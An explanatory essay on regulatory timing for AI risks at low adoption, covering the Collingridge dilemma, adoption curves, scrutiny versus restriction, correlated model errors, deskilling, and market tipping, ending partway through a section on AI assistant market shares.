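# When should regulators act on an AI risk that is still at low adoption?

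## Why timing is hard when a technology is still little used

A regulator can act on a new technology early, with little evidence of harm, or late, when people and firms have come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that controlling a technology is difficult because in its early stages, when it can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." He called this the dilemma of control, though most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

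*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, the harm was obvious, but changing the car had become very hard.

A technology becomes more expensive to correct as other things come to depend on it, because they must change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds a political reason: the people who profit from a product, or rely on it, organise to keep it. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), Collingridge found that technologies that were slow and expensive to correct, such as system-built tower blocks, nuclear power and the space shuttle, had long lead times,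 large units, heavy capital spending and a dependence on specialised infrastructure. A chatbot has few of these features, since its maker can change it overnight, but whatever users and firms have built on top of it may be harder to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a study of AI policy proposals, notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

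The UCLA article points out that industrial democracies have reduced many environmental and safety risks since the 1970s. That history contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma, under which all control of technology would be futile. One reason they succeeded is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm, which regulators can anticipate. For example, chemists already know what the exhaust from a new engine does. Regulators have done worse where the harm depends on how people behave around a product, and where one name covers a loose set of capabilities, as the article says "artificial intelligence" does. Croy notes that knowledge comes in degrees. An engineer in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) observes that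 Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

In the success stories, governments typically let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The UCLA article counts this as success only if nature is forgiving enough to avoid sudden collapse or irreversible damage before the cleanup. If that condition fails, regulating later is no remedy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) goes further and argues that in complex systems the case for strong intervention may weaken with time. A regulator who acts early, knowing little, might prevent harm that a better-informed regulator might be too late to stop.

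### How use spreads

Adoption is how widely people use a product or practice, measured as a count or as a share of those who could use it. It rarely grows in a straight line. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) traced the spread of hybrid seed across American farms and found an S-shaped curve almost everywhere. Growth was slow at first, fastest around the midpoint, and slow again near the final level. Three quantities describe such a curve: its starting date, its speed and its ceiling. In the fastest areas, around Iowa, hybrids typically took about four years to go from 12 to 88 per cent of farmers' corn acreage.

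The table shows an imaginary product spreading at that speed from 1 per cent adoption towards a ceiling of 100 per cent. Its growth follows a logistic curve, the standard mathematical version of the S.

| Year | Share of potential users | Gain over the year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 18.7 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 24.4 |
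| 6 | 80.3% | 20.3 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 11.4 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 5.1 |

In year 2, about 7 per cent of potential users have the product. An official who extended the last year's gain in a straight line would expect about 20 per cent three years later, but the true figure is 60 per cent. Seven per cent is three doublings from a majority (14, 28, 56), and at this speed the next doubling takes about nine months. If a government needs three years to turn a worry into a binding rule, and officials first note the worry at 7 per cent, most potential users will already have the product when the rule is made.

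Iowa adopted hybrid corn at almost exactly this pace. Hybrid seed covered 0.7 per cent of the state's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5 per cent in 1943, according to figures in Sutch (2008), *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. Sutch says adoption "tended to be irreversible", because farmers had invested in tractors and fertiliser tanks and could not save their own seed for replanting. Griliches attributed the switch to higher profits, but Sutch finds no unambiguous economic advantage for hybrids in 1936. He attributes the early uptake to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary had founded the leading hybrid seed company. If Sutch is right, fast uptake is weak evidence that a product is good for its users.

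Nobody knows in advance how widely a technology will eventually be used. Griliches found that hybrid corn levelled off at between 30 and 60 per cent of the acreage in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, so a 20 per cent share there was already at least a third of the eventual level. He was studying a successful technology, and many products never become widely used. Low adoption therefore doesn't rule out widespread use later, but it doesn't predict it either.

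American firms' use of AI has so far followed the lower part of such a curve. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services when the Census Bureau began asking in September 2023, and about 10 per cent did by late 2025. That is roughly half as fast as the corn spread in Iowa. The Bureau then widened its question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18 per cent. On the wider question, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives a six-survey average of 40.7 per cent for firms with 250 or more employees in early October 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) gives a still higher figure from an index that the company Ramp builds from corporate spending, in which more than half of businesses were paying for AI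 by September 2026.

Whether AI was still at low adoption in late 2025 depended on what was counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys, which found that about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI at work, and about 78 per cent of the workforce had an employer that had adopted AI in some form. Regulators are usually concerned with a single product or practice, which may be at 1 per cent adoption even when AI as a whole has passed 50 per cent.

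### False alarms and missed harms

A regulator can raise a false alarm by acting on a risk that would not have materialised, or miss a harm by failing to act on one that does. The regulator cannot rule out either error while a product is little used, because much of the evidence comes from use. Demanding more proof before acting makes false alarms rarer but missed harms more common.

Regulating too early and regulating too late also hurt different people. According to the UCLA article, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. A company whose product is blocked knows what it has lost and will complain loudly, but people who will be hurt in five years by a harm the regulator missed do not yet know it. This makes waiting politically easier. Croy, however, argues against Collingridge that the certainty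 of some mistakes does not justify extensive precautions, since the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial.

Early figures often don't resolve disagreements over whether to regulate. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 94.6 per cent reported no change in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7 per cent did two years later, with the rest split about evenly between growth and cuts. People worried about false alarms will see this as a good reason to have left AI alone, while those worried about missed harms will reply that most firms had barely begun to use it. The answers are evidence against large and immediate job losses within firms, but regulators can't infer from them what would happen if use were three or four times as high.

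### Scrutiny and restriction

Regulators can act through scrutiny or restriction. Scrutiny covers duties to report, register, undergo testing or answer an investigation while the product stays on the market. Restriction limits what firms may sell or people may use, through a cap, a condition or a ban.

Collingridge's dilemma concerns how much a government must know to justify controlling a technology. Scrutiny requires far less evidence than restriction does. A plausible account of how a product might hurt people is reason enough to ask its maker for data. If the concern proves false, the request will have wasted some staff time and paperwork. A ban based on the same evidence could deprive many people of something useful, and it would also end the use that might have shown the concern was false.

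*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a diverse camp of researchers and commentators who want to avoid "highly committal policy" without compelling evidence. The paper responds that postponing rules on transparency and accountability for lack of evidence is counterproductive. Both positions can be right, because highly committal policy is mostly restriction, while transparency rules are a form of scrutiny, which is one of the main ways governments get evidence. A person can consistently hold that regulators should start examining a product now and still allow its sale for years.

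Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict the effects of new technologies. He recommended making decisions that are quick and cheap to correct, and monitoring them continuously, by which he meant "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error." Croy rejects much of the theory but reaches a similar conclusion. He would let schools and universities introduce new teaching software whose effects nobody can predict accurately, as long as monitoring starts early.

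Scrutiny has limits. Croy observes that in 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so a regulator needs at least some idea of which harm to look for. Reporting duties also burden small firms more than large ones. Scrutiny does not stop a product, so if the harm becomes permanent before the evidence is in, the regulator still has to decide whether to restrict the product without that evidence. People will still disagree about that decision even after they have separated scrutiny from restriction.

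### Why competition law is the place to look for practice

Competition law (antitrust) has more experience with this kind of decision than any other field. Companies above a certain size must notify the authorities before they merge, and a court may presume that a firm above a certain market share has market power unless the firm shows otherwise. Competition lawyers have also argued for decades about whether to step in before or after a market tips, which means that it shifts, largely by its own momentum, from several rivals to one dominant firm. An authority that acts early may hold back a company that was winning on merit, but if it waits, there may be no rivals left to protect. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma. Market-share thresholds are harder to apply to AI risk, because market share is a rough measure of power over rivals and customers, and a product with a tiny share can still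 injure the people who use it.

Three AI risks require regulators to judge when to act. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, may make some users emotionally dependent on them. Prices may rise when competing sellers let the same algorithm set them. Banks that rely on the same few AI suppliers may all run into trouble at once if one supplier fails.

For a risk of this kind, an authority can take the decision in the following order:

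1. Find out whether the harm becomes harder to undo as use spreads.
2. Judge whether the market is about to tip towards one firm, and see which thresholds and early powers competition law offers if it is.
3. Weigh what waiting would teach against what it would cost.
4. Choose what to count, such as users, firms or transactions.
5. Estimate the point of no return, the level of adoption beyond which undoing the harm would cost more than society will in practice pay, and work back from it to a trigger, the level at which the authority must or may act.
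6. Match the strength of the response to the level of adoption, from scrutiny up to restriction.

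## Find out whether the harm becomes harder to undo as use spreads

A regulator can wait for evidence if it will still be able to remedy the harm when the evidence arrives. It should therefore first find out what would happen to the harm if the product disappeared tomorrow, and whether the answer would change once ten times as many people used it. On this test, harms from AI fall into four kinds.

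Some harms can't be controlled as soon as a system is released. The usual example is a developer that publishes the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained system) of a dangerous model. Anyone who has copied the file can run, alter and share it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Other harms grow in proportion to use and stop when use stops. If a chatbot gives wrong answers about tax, twice as many users will make about twice as many mistakes on their returns. Once the maker fixes the chatbot, it stops causing new mistakes.

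A harm may also stay small until use passes a critical share and then jump. If an AI supplier fails and one bank in twenty relies on it, those banks' customers can use another bank for a day, but if half the banks rely on it, customers may have no alternative.

Finally, a harm may continue after people stop using the product. Doctors who have relied on AI to spot signs of disease may miss more of them without it than they did before they started using it.

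| Kind of harm | Effect of withdrawing the product | What should prompt a regulator to act |
|---|---|---|
| Complete on release | Almost none, because copies remain | The model's capabilities, tested before release |
| Proportional to use | New harm stops | Often nothing beyond ordinary liability |
| Jumps at a critical share | Harm stops, if users can manage without the product | Adoption, counted as reliance on one supplier or on similar models |
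| Outlasts the product | Harm continues for months or years | Adoption, while alternatives still exist |

One product can cause several of these. The tax chatbot's errors increase in proportion to its use, but if accountants rely on it long enough to forget tax law, they will still lack that knowledge after they stop using it.

### Where adoption triggers help

A trigger based on adoption is useless against the release of dangerous model weights, because the model has no users when the decision to release them is made. A rule has to depend on what the model can do, which means testing it before release. Misuse still takes time after release, so defenders can repair some vulnerable software first, but they can only limit the damage.

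Ordinary liability is often enough when harm is proportional to use. The damages the maker owes grow as fast as the harm, so it has more and more reason to fix the product, and a late fix works as well as an early one. Liability works this way only if victims notice their loss, can trace it to the product and can find a defendant able to pay. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening model, for example, rarely learns why. An authority may need to regulate in such cases, but correction does not become harder past any particular level of adoption.

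Regulators do face a deadline with the other two kinds of harm. If a harm rises sharply once adoption reaches a critical share, a restriction achieves little when adoption is far below that share and comes too late when adoption is above it. If a harm outlasts the product, every new user adds to the lasting damage, and the people and services needed to repair it may be disappearing at the same time.

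### Correlated failure from shared models

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, can do damage even without an unexpected shock. Critics used to compare it to planting a single crop, which does well in normal years but fails everywhere at once when a new disease arrives.

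In one model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both used their own judgement, the second firm would assess the remaining candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however good the human judges are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both rationally adopt, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. A near-perfect algorithm would still lead to better hires than the human judges. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is on average better than the second choice. The second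 is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

Recent measurements suggest that buying from different suppliers protects firms from this problem less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

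*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent.

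Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how far numbers can help. Suppose that N models each make errors with variance σ², a measure of their typical size, and that the average correlation between the errors of any two models is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. In a test of seven models on 64 trading decisions, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging ten such models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 if the models were independent.

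Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single asset, in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With sound information, prices tracked the asset's true value more closely as the AI share rose. When every AI trader received the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, pricing errors grew with the AI share and reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders alone. A regulator who watched such a market only in ordinary times would see pricing become more accurate as adoption rose, and would have no warning of these errors.

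In that simulation the damage rose steeply with the AI share, but the paper does not identify a threshold at which it jumps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives one from theory. A supplier becomes a more valuable target as more institutions depend on it, and once their number passes a threshold, a rational attacker will concentrate on that supplier. Better security at the supplier, or heavier penalties for attackers who are identified, would change the threshold, which nobody has measured for a real supplier.

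The critical share can also be very small, depending on which organisations make it up. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number affected at 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total, and attributes the broad effects to the kind of enterprises that used CrowdStrike. This was not an AI failure, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar dependence on a few AI models in healthcare, finance and education. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which covers British finance, points out that a single firm cannot see how many others share its supplier. Only an authority that collects this information from all the firms can see how many depend on the same one.

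Raghavan has since become less worried about some forms of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the complaint that a shared hiring algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They argue that the number of jobs stays the same, and so does the number of people left without one. They accept that separate algorithms can pool more information, but suggest that a single system combining many algorithms could do at least as well, if anyone can build it. The failure of majority voting on Colombian law suggests that simple ways of combining algorithms may not work well.

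Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations found both a harm and a benefit to applicants when firms rank them similarly. If 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants and rank them independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent got none. But when each firm had one post to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because those with offers had more to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

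Correlated failure matters most where simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures spread over time, as in payments, hospitals and asset prices. It matters less in hiring, because someone will fill the post.

### How a harm outlasts the product

People lose skills when a tool does the work, because they practise less and pay less attention. The best-known evidence in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and used it on some days but not others. The study covers 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. It compares their unassisted work in the three months before the AI arrived with their unassisted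 work in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the start of 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The two clinics that had found the most adenomas at first also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to their usual level. But the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and that should have raised the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians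 losing skills to AI.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study could not show whether their loss of skill would last after they stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested this directly, following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, although three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI period.

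The damage therefore looks easy to reverse for doctors who learned to work without AI. But neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start. If such doctors never learn to work unaided, switching off the AI will not give them the skill, and someone will have to teach them. That is easy while most senior doctors still have the skill, but it will become hard once they retire.

People can form habits faster than they lose skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, one group solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, lost it without warning, and then solved three more problems alone. They got 71 per cent right, against 77 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers got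 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent.

In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems, but in the second that difference was too small to rule out chance. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they are evidence of how a habit of dependence might start, but not of how long it would last or whether a stronger attachment, such as one to a companion chatbot, would work the same way.

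Even people who keep their skills may have no older service to return to. As customers move to a new product, the old service loses income while many of its costs stay the same. Eventually it closes, its staff find other work and its equipment is scrapped. A bank that has dismissed the staff who reviewed loans by hand cannot switch off its lending model and return to manual review within days. Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join, can draw customers away from the alternatives faster.

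Growth can also make a product politically difficult to restrict. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies that make changing the law a significant part of their business plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can act. It then asks its users to defend it.

Pollman and Barry's summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) gives the example of DraftKings and FanDuel, which run paid contests based on the performance of real athletes. The two companies paid millions to settle investigations and mobilised their users to help win legislation that allowed them to operate. Early on, a ban would have inconvenienced two small companies, but by then it would also have affected the many voters who enjoyed the contests.

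A company that has become too big to ban is not necessarily harmful, since its popular support may mean that the old law was bad. But a regulator who postpones a decision should expect more opposition later, and some companies to plan for it. Collier, Dubal and Carter found in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that Uber's battles in American cities, state legislatures and courts did not fit existing models of regulation.

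### Reversal cost

People call a technology "irreversible" too easily. Almost any adoption can be reversed with enough money and effort. Governments took the lead out of petrol after decades of use, and the Norwegian doctors did about as well after losing their AI as before they had it. A regulator who treats every popular product as irreversible will raise many false alarms.

"Irreversible" is the wrong word for a harm that could be undone with enough money, time and effort, so regulators should estimate what undoing it would require. The estimate should include everything society would have to spend or give up to return people to roughly where they would have been without the product, such as retraining, rebuilding services that have closed, and the benefits users would lose. It should also include time, because training specialists is slow even with unlimited money. Deaths and the publication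 of model weights cannot be undone at all, so "irreversible" is the correct word for them.

A harm becomes harder to undo as use spreads if the cost of reversal per user rises with the number of users. Suppose some of 1,000 clinics adopt an AI system that they later have to abandon. If 5 per cent have adopted it, neighbouring clinics can lend staff, and going back costs £10,000 per clinic, or £500,000 in all. If 60 per cent have adopted it, few people still have the old skills and the training courses are full, so going back costs £50,000 per clinic, or £30 million in all. Adoption is twelve times higher in the second case, and the total cost of reversal is sixty times higher.

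Society may become less willing to bear the burden of undoing the harm as adoption grows, because more voters use the product. If so, the harm becomes too hard to undo at a lower level of adoption than it otherwise would. Regulators can disagree about how large the burden is and how much of it society would accept, and still see which way each is moving.

If a product would be hard to give up, that is a reason to restrict it only when there is also a real chance that it does serious harm. Giving up electricity would be ruinous, but mainly because electricity is so useful.

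### Questions to ask about a particular product

An official can begin with these:

1. Could the maker withdraw the product at all? If copies would stay in circulation, user numbers will come too late, and testing has to happen before release.
2. If the maker withdrew it today, what harm would remain in a year? If none would, and victims can recognise their losses and sue, the courts may be enough.
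3. Which organisations would stop working at the same hour if this model failed, and what services do they run? The answer should include suppliers that depend on it indirectly.
4. Do the rival models make the same mistakes? Giving them identical questions and counting their shared wrong answers is a cheap way to find out.
5. Can people still do the task without the product, and is anyone still learning how? Clinics that switch their AI off on some days can measure this.
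6. Who still provides the alternative, and could they survive on half their present customers?
7. What would reversal cost per user today, and what would it cost at ten times the present use?
8. Who would campaign against a restriction now, and how many more would join them in two years?

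## Judge whether a market is about to tip towards one firm

A harm is easier to undo while people can still switch to another product. If a market tips, those alternatives can disappear within a few years, and tipping may start while the leader's share is still modest. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Market tipping* (2025), a guide for its own cases, a market can tip to a few firms as well as to one.

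Customers can benefit when a market tips. Oxera's *Tipping* (2021), an article from an economic consultancy, gives the example of Blu-ray and HD DVD, two rival formats for high-definition discs. While both survived, each offered only some of the films. After several studios chose Blu-ray, HD DVD's main backer gave up in 2008, and viewers then needed only one player. Oxera therefore separates tipping from entrenchment, in which the winner would probably keep its position even if conditions changed. Entrenchment is the greater danger for a regulator worried about an AI harm, because it leaves customers without an alternative.

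### Why a lead can grow by itself

Network effects are the main cause of tipping. They are direct when users want to reach one another, as on a messaging app, and indirect when two groups attract each other. On a used-car website, for example, buyers come for the dealers' ads, and dealers advertise there to reach those buyers.

Data can have a similar effect even if users don't care who else uses the product. A search engine with more users collects more queries and clicks. Its engineers use them to improve the results, which brings in more users. Rare queries contribute most to this effect. The Danish guide cites a US court's finding that 93 per cent of unique search phrases were entered only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Microsoft's Bing.

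Switching costs protect a firm's lead, though they don't create it. They include the time it takes to learn a new service and the loss of anything stored in the old one, such as playlists or contacts. Large firms also have lower costs per user, which helps them whether or not customers care about the size of the network.

Expectations matter too, because people choose a network partly by how large they expect it to become. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects one network to win, everyone joins it and it wins, though its rival could have won if people had expected that instead.

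### A worked example

W. Brian Arthur modelled the role of chance in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model works as follows with small, invented numbers. People move to a town one at a time, and each picks one of two messaging apps, A or B. Half of them prefer A's design and half prefer B's, and they arrive in random order. The value of an app to a newcomer is

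value = 10 if it is the preferred design, or 6 if not, + 0.1 × number of existing users

At first everyone picks the design they prefer, and the lead switches between A and B by chance. Once A leads by 41 users, its larger network is worth 4.1 points more than B's, which outweighs the 4 points that someone who prefers B would gain from B's design. From then on, every newcomer picks A.

A lead that changes by one at random takes on average 41², or 1,681, steps to reach 41 in one direction or the other. If A gets there after exactly that many newcomers, the market develops like this:

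| Newcomers since the lead reached 41 | Users of A | Users of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 861 | 820 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1,861 | 820 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 5,861 | 820 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 10,861 | 820 | 93% |

The two apps are equally good throughout. When the market tips, A has 51 per cent of it. An authority that waited for A's share to reach 70 per cent would act more than 1,000 newcomers too late. But A can also have a high share long before the market tips. If eight of the first ten newcomers happen to like A, it has 80 per cent of the market but a lead of only six users, which chance can easily reverse.

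Multi-homing, or using several competing services at once, slows tipping. Suppose three quarters of each app's users also install the other one, so that people can reach them on either. Only the remaining quarter give the larger app an advantage, so A needs a lead of 161 before B-lovers choose it instead. That takes 25,921 newcomers on average, about fifteen times as many as before. If everybody installs both apps, the lead makes no difference.

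Stronger differences in taste also delay tipping. If people value their preferred design 8 points more than the other, instead of 4, the lead has to reach 81 before the market tips, which takes about four times as many newcomers as in the original example. And if people only care about their 30 closest friends, an app's network can never be worth more than 3 points to anyone, which is too little to overcome a 4-point difference in taste, so both apps can survive indefinitely.

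### Whether the wrong product can win

In Arthur's model, an inferior technology can win through early luck. The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a different layout in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments had shown that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

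In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence. They found the Navy's study badly designed and open to suspicion, since Dvorak was the Navy's expert on time and motion. In a 1956 study for the US government, ten typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who received extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if another layout were much better, somebody could make money by helping people switch.

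Their criticism undermines QWERTY as proof that markets lock in bad products, but both sides agree that QWERTY became the standard and remained so. A regulator needs only that point of agreement to judge whether a harm will become hard to undo. The quality of the winner matters later, when the regulator chooses a remedy, because moving everyone to a different product achieves little if that product is no better.

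### Markets that tipped, and one that tipped back

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority considers online search the clearest case of a tipped market. Google has had about 90 per cent of searches worldwide since at least 2009. It entered after other search engines but ranked pages better than they did, and it then had far more data to improve with. When Google began showing Android users in the EU a choice of search engines in 2019, its share did not noticeably change.

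By contrast, the leading web browser has changed twice since 1995. Netscape had over 80 per cent of users when Microsoft launched Internet Explorer that year. Netscape charged about $50 for its browser, while Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and made deals with computer manufacturers to pre-install it. Internet Explorer reached 95 per cent of users in 2004. But Microsoft updated it only once between 2001 and 2006, and Firefox and then Google's Chrome took its users. Chrome overtook it in 2012 and had 66 per cent of users in 2025, with Apple's Safari second at 17 per cent.

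Users lose little by switching browsers, because websites work in the others too. That was less true in the 1990s, and the Danish guide attributes the change partly to competition cases that made Microsoft open its systems to rivals. A 95 per cent share therefore did not make dominance permanent, but customers still spent years with a neglected product.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority accepts that a market can tip and later recover. It argues that if only permanent tipping counted, an authority would have to wait many years before calling any market tipped, and by then it could no longer prevent anything.

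Myspace was the largest social network from 2005 to 2008 and then collapsed. Oxera cites this as a warning that a market can appear to tip towards one firm and then go to another. Britain's competition authority doubted that the market had ever tipped to Myspace, which led for only a couple of years while the number of users was growing rapidly.

Facebook has lasted far longer, and the European Commission considers its owner, Meta, dominant in personal social networks. The Danish guide nevertheless concludes that the market has not tipped, partly because the average user visits nearly seven social media platforms a month. It adds that this conclusion might change if Facebook, Instagram and TikTok belonged to separate markets.

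A lead can rest on something other than network effects. In 2014 the Danish used-car site Bilbasen had about as many advertisements as its rival Biltorvet but five times as many visits. If buyers had gone where the dealers advertised, the visits should have been more equal. However, a boycott of Bilbasen by Peugeot dealers may have inflated Biltorvet's number of advertisements. Rivals of a successful firm also have their own reasons to say that a market is tipping. The dealers' association defended the boycott by claiming that the market had tipped, but the Danish Competition Council found the boycott illegal whether or not it had.

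### Signs an authority can observe

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority lists eleven conditions that make tipping more likely:

- strong network effects
- high switching costs
- users who stick to one service
- an advantage from data
- economies of scale
- a family of connected products
- an early lead
- free services
- similar products and similar tastes
- rival services that don't work together
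- slow innovation

It does not specify how many conditions a market must meet, and it warns against counting one fact twice. For example, people may stick to one service because switching is hard, so these would not be two independent signs of tipping.

These conditions help an official decide which markets to watch. To judge whether a market is tipping now, the official also needs evidence of what its customers and firms are doing.

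| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's share rises year after year | Customers are moving to one firm | The answer depends on what is counted and which products are included |
| New customers favour the leader more than earlier ones did | The lead itself is attracting people | The leader may have improved its product |
| Few people use a second service | Rivals must persuade customers to leave the leader | Varied tastes can keep several firms alive anyway, as with newspapers |
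| Few customers switch | Leaving is difficult | Satisfied customers stay too |
| The leader has exclusive distribution deals | Rivals can't reach customers as cheaply | Such deals can also encourage investment or help a product to reach customers |
| The leader's product is the default | Many users never make a choice | A weak product can fail despite being the default |

The choices of new customers deserve more attention than they usually get. In the messaging example, A's share of new customers jumps from half to all when the market tips, while its share of all users is still 51 per cent. The change would be more gradual in a real market, but it would still appear among new customers first. Oxera suggests that growth keeps a market open because a challenger can compete for people who are not yet attached to any network, but this is true only while a good number of them choose the challenger.

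Figures on multi-homing can make tipping look less likely than it is if they count everyone who has an account with a second service. Someone who opens a rival app once a month brings it little business. An authority should ask how people divide their time or spending between services, and whether they would move more of it to rivals if the leader got worse.

The evidence on defaults is mixed. After a competition case in 2009, Microsoft had to show Windows users in the EU a choice of browsers. According to the Danish guide, 795 million views of that screen led to 165 million new installations, or about one for every five views. Google pays Apple at least ten billion dollars a year to remain the default search engine in Safari, which suggests that defaults have an effect. But Microsoft's current browser, Edge, has grown only slowly despite being the default on Windows.

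### Whether AI assistants are tipping

In 2026 the share of the leading AI assistant, OpenAI's ChatGPT, was below 50 per cent, above 81 per cent or about 95 per cent, depending on the source. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users but that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion visits to six chatbots through websites and apps in September. Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA*, reported that of every 100 people who reached a website through an AI assistant in August, 95 came from ChatGPT and fewer than three from Gemini.

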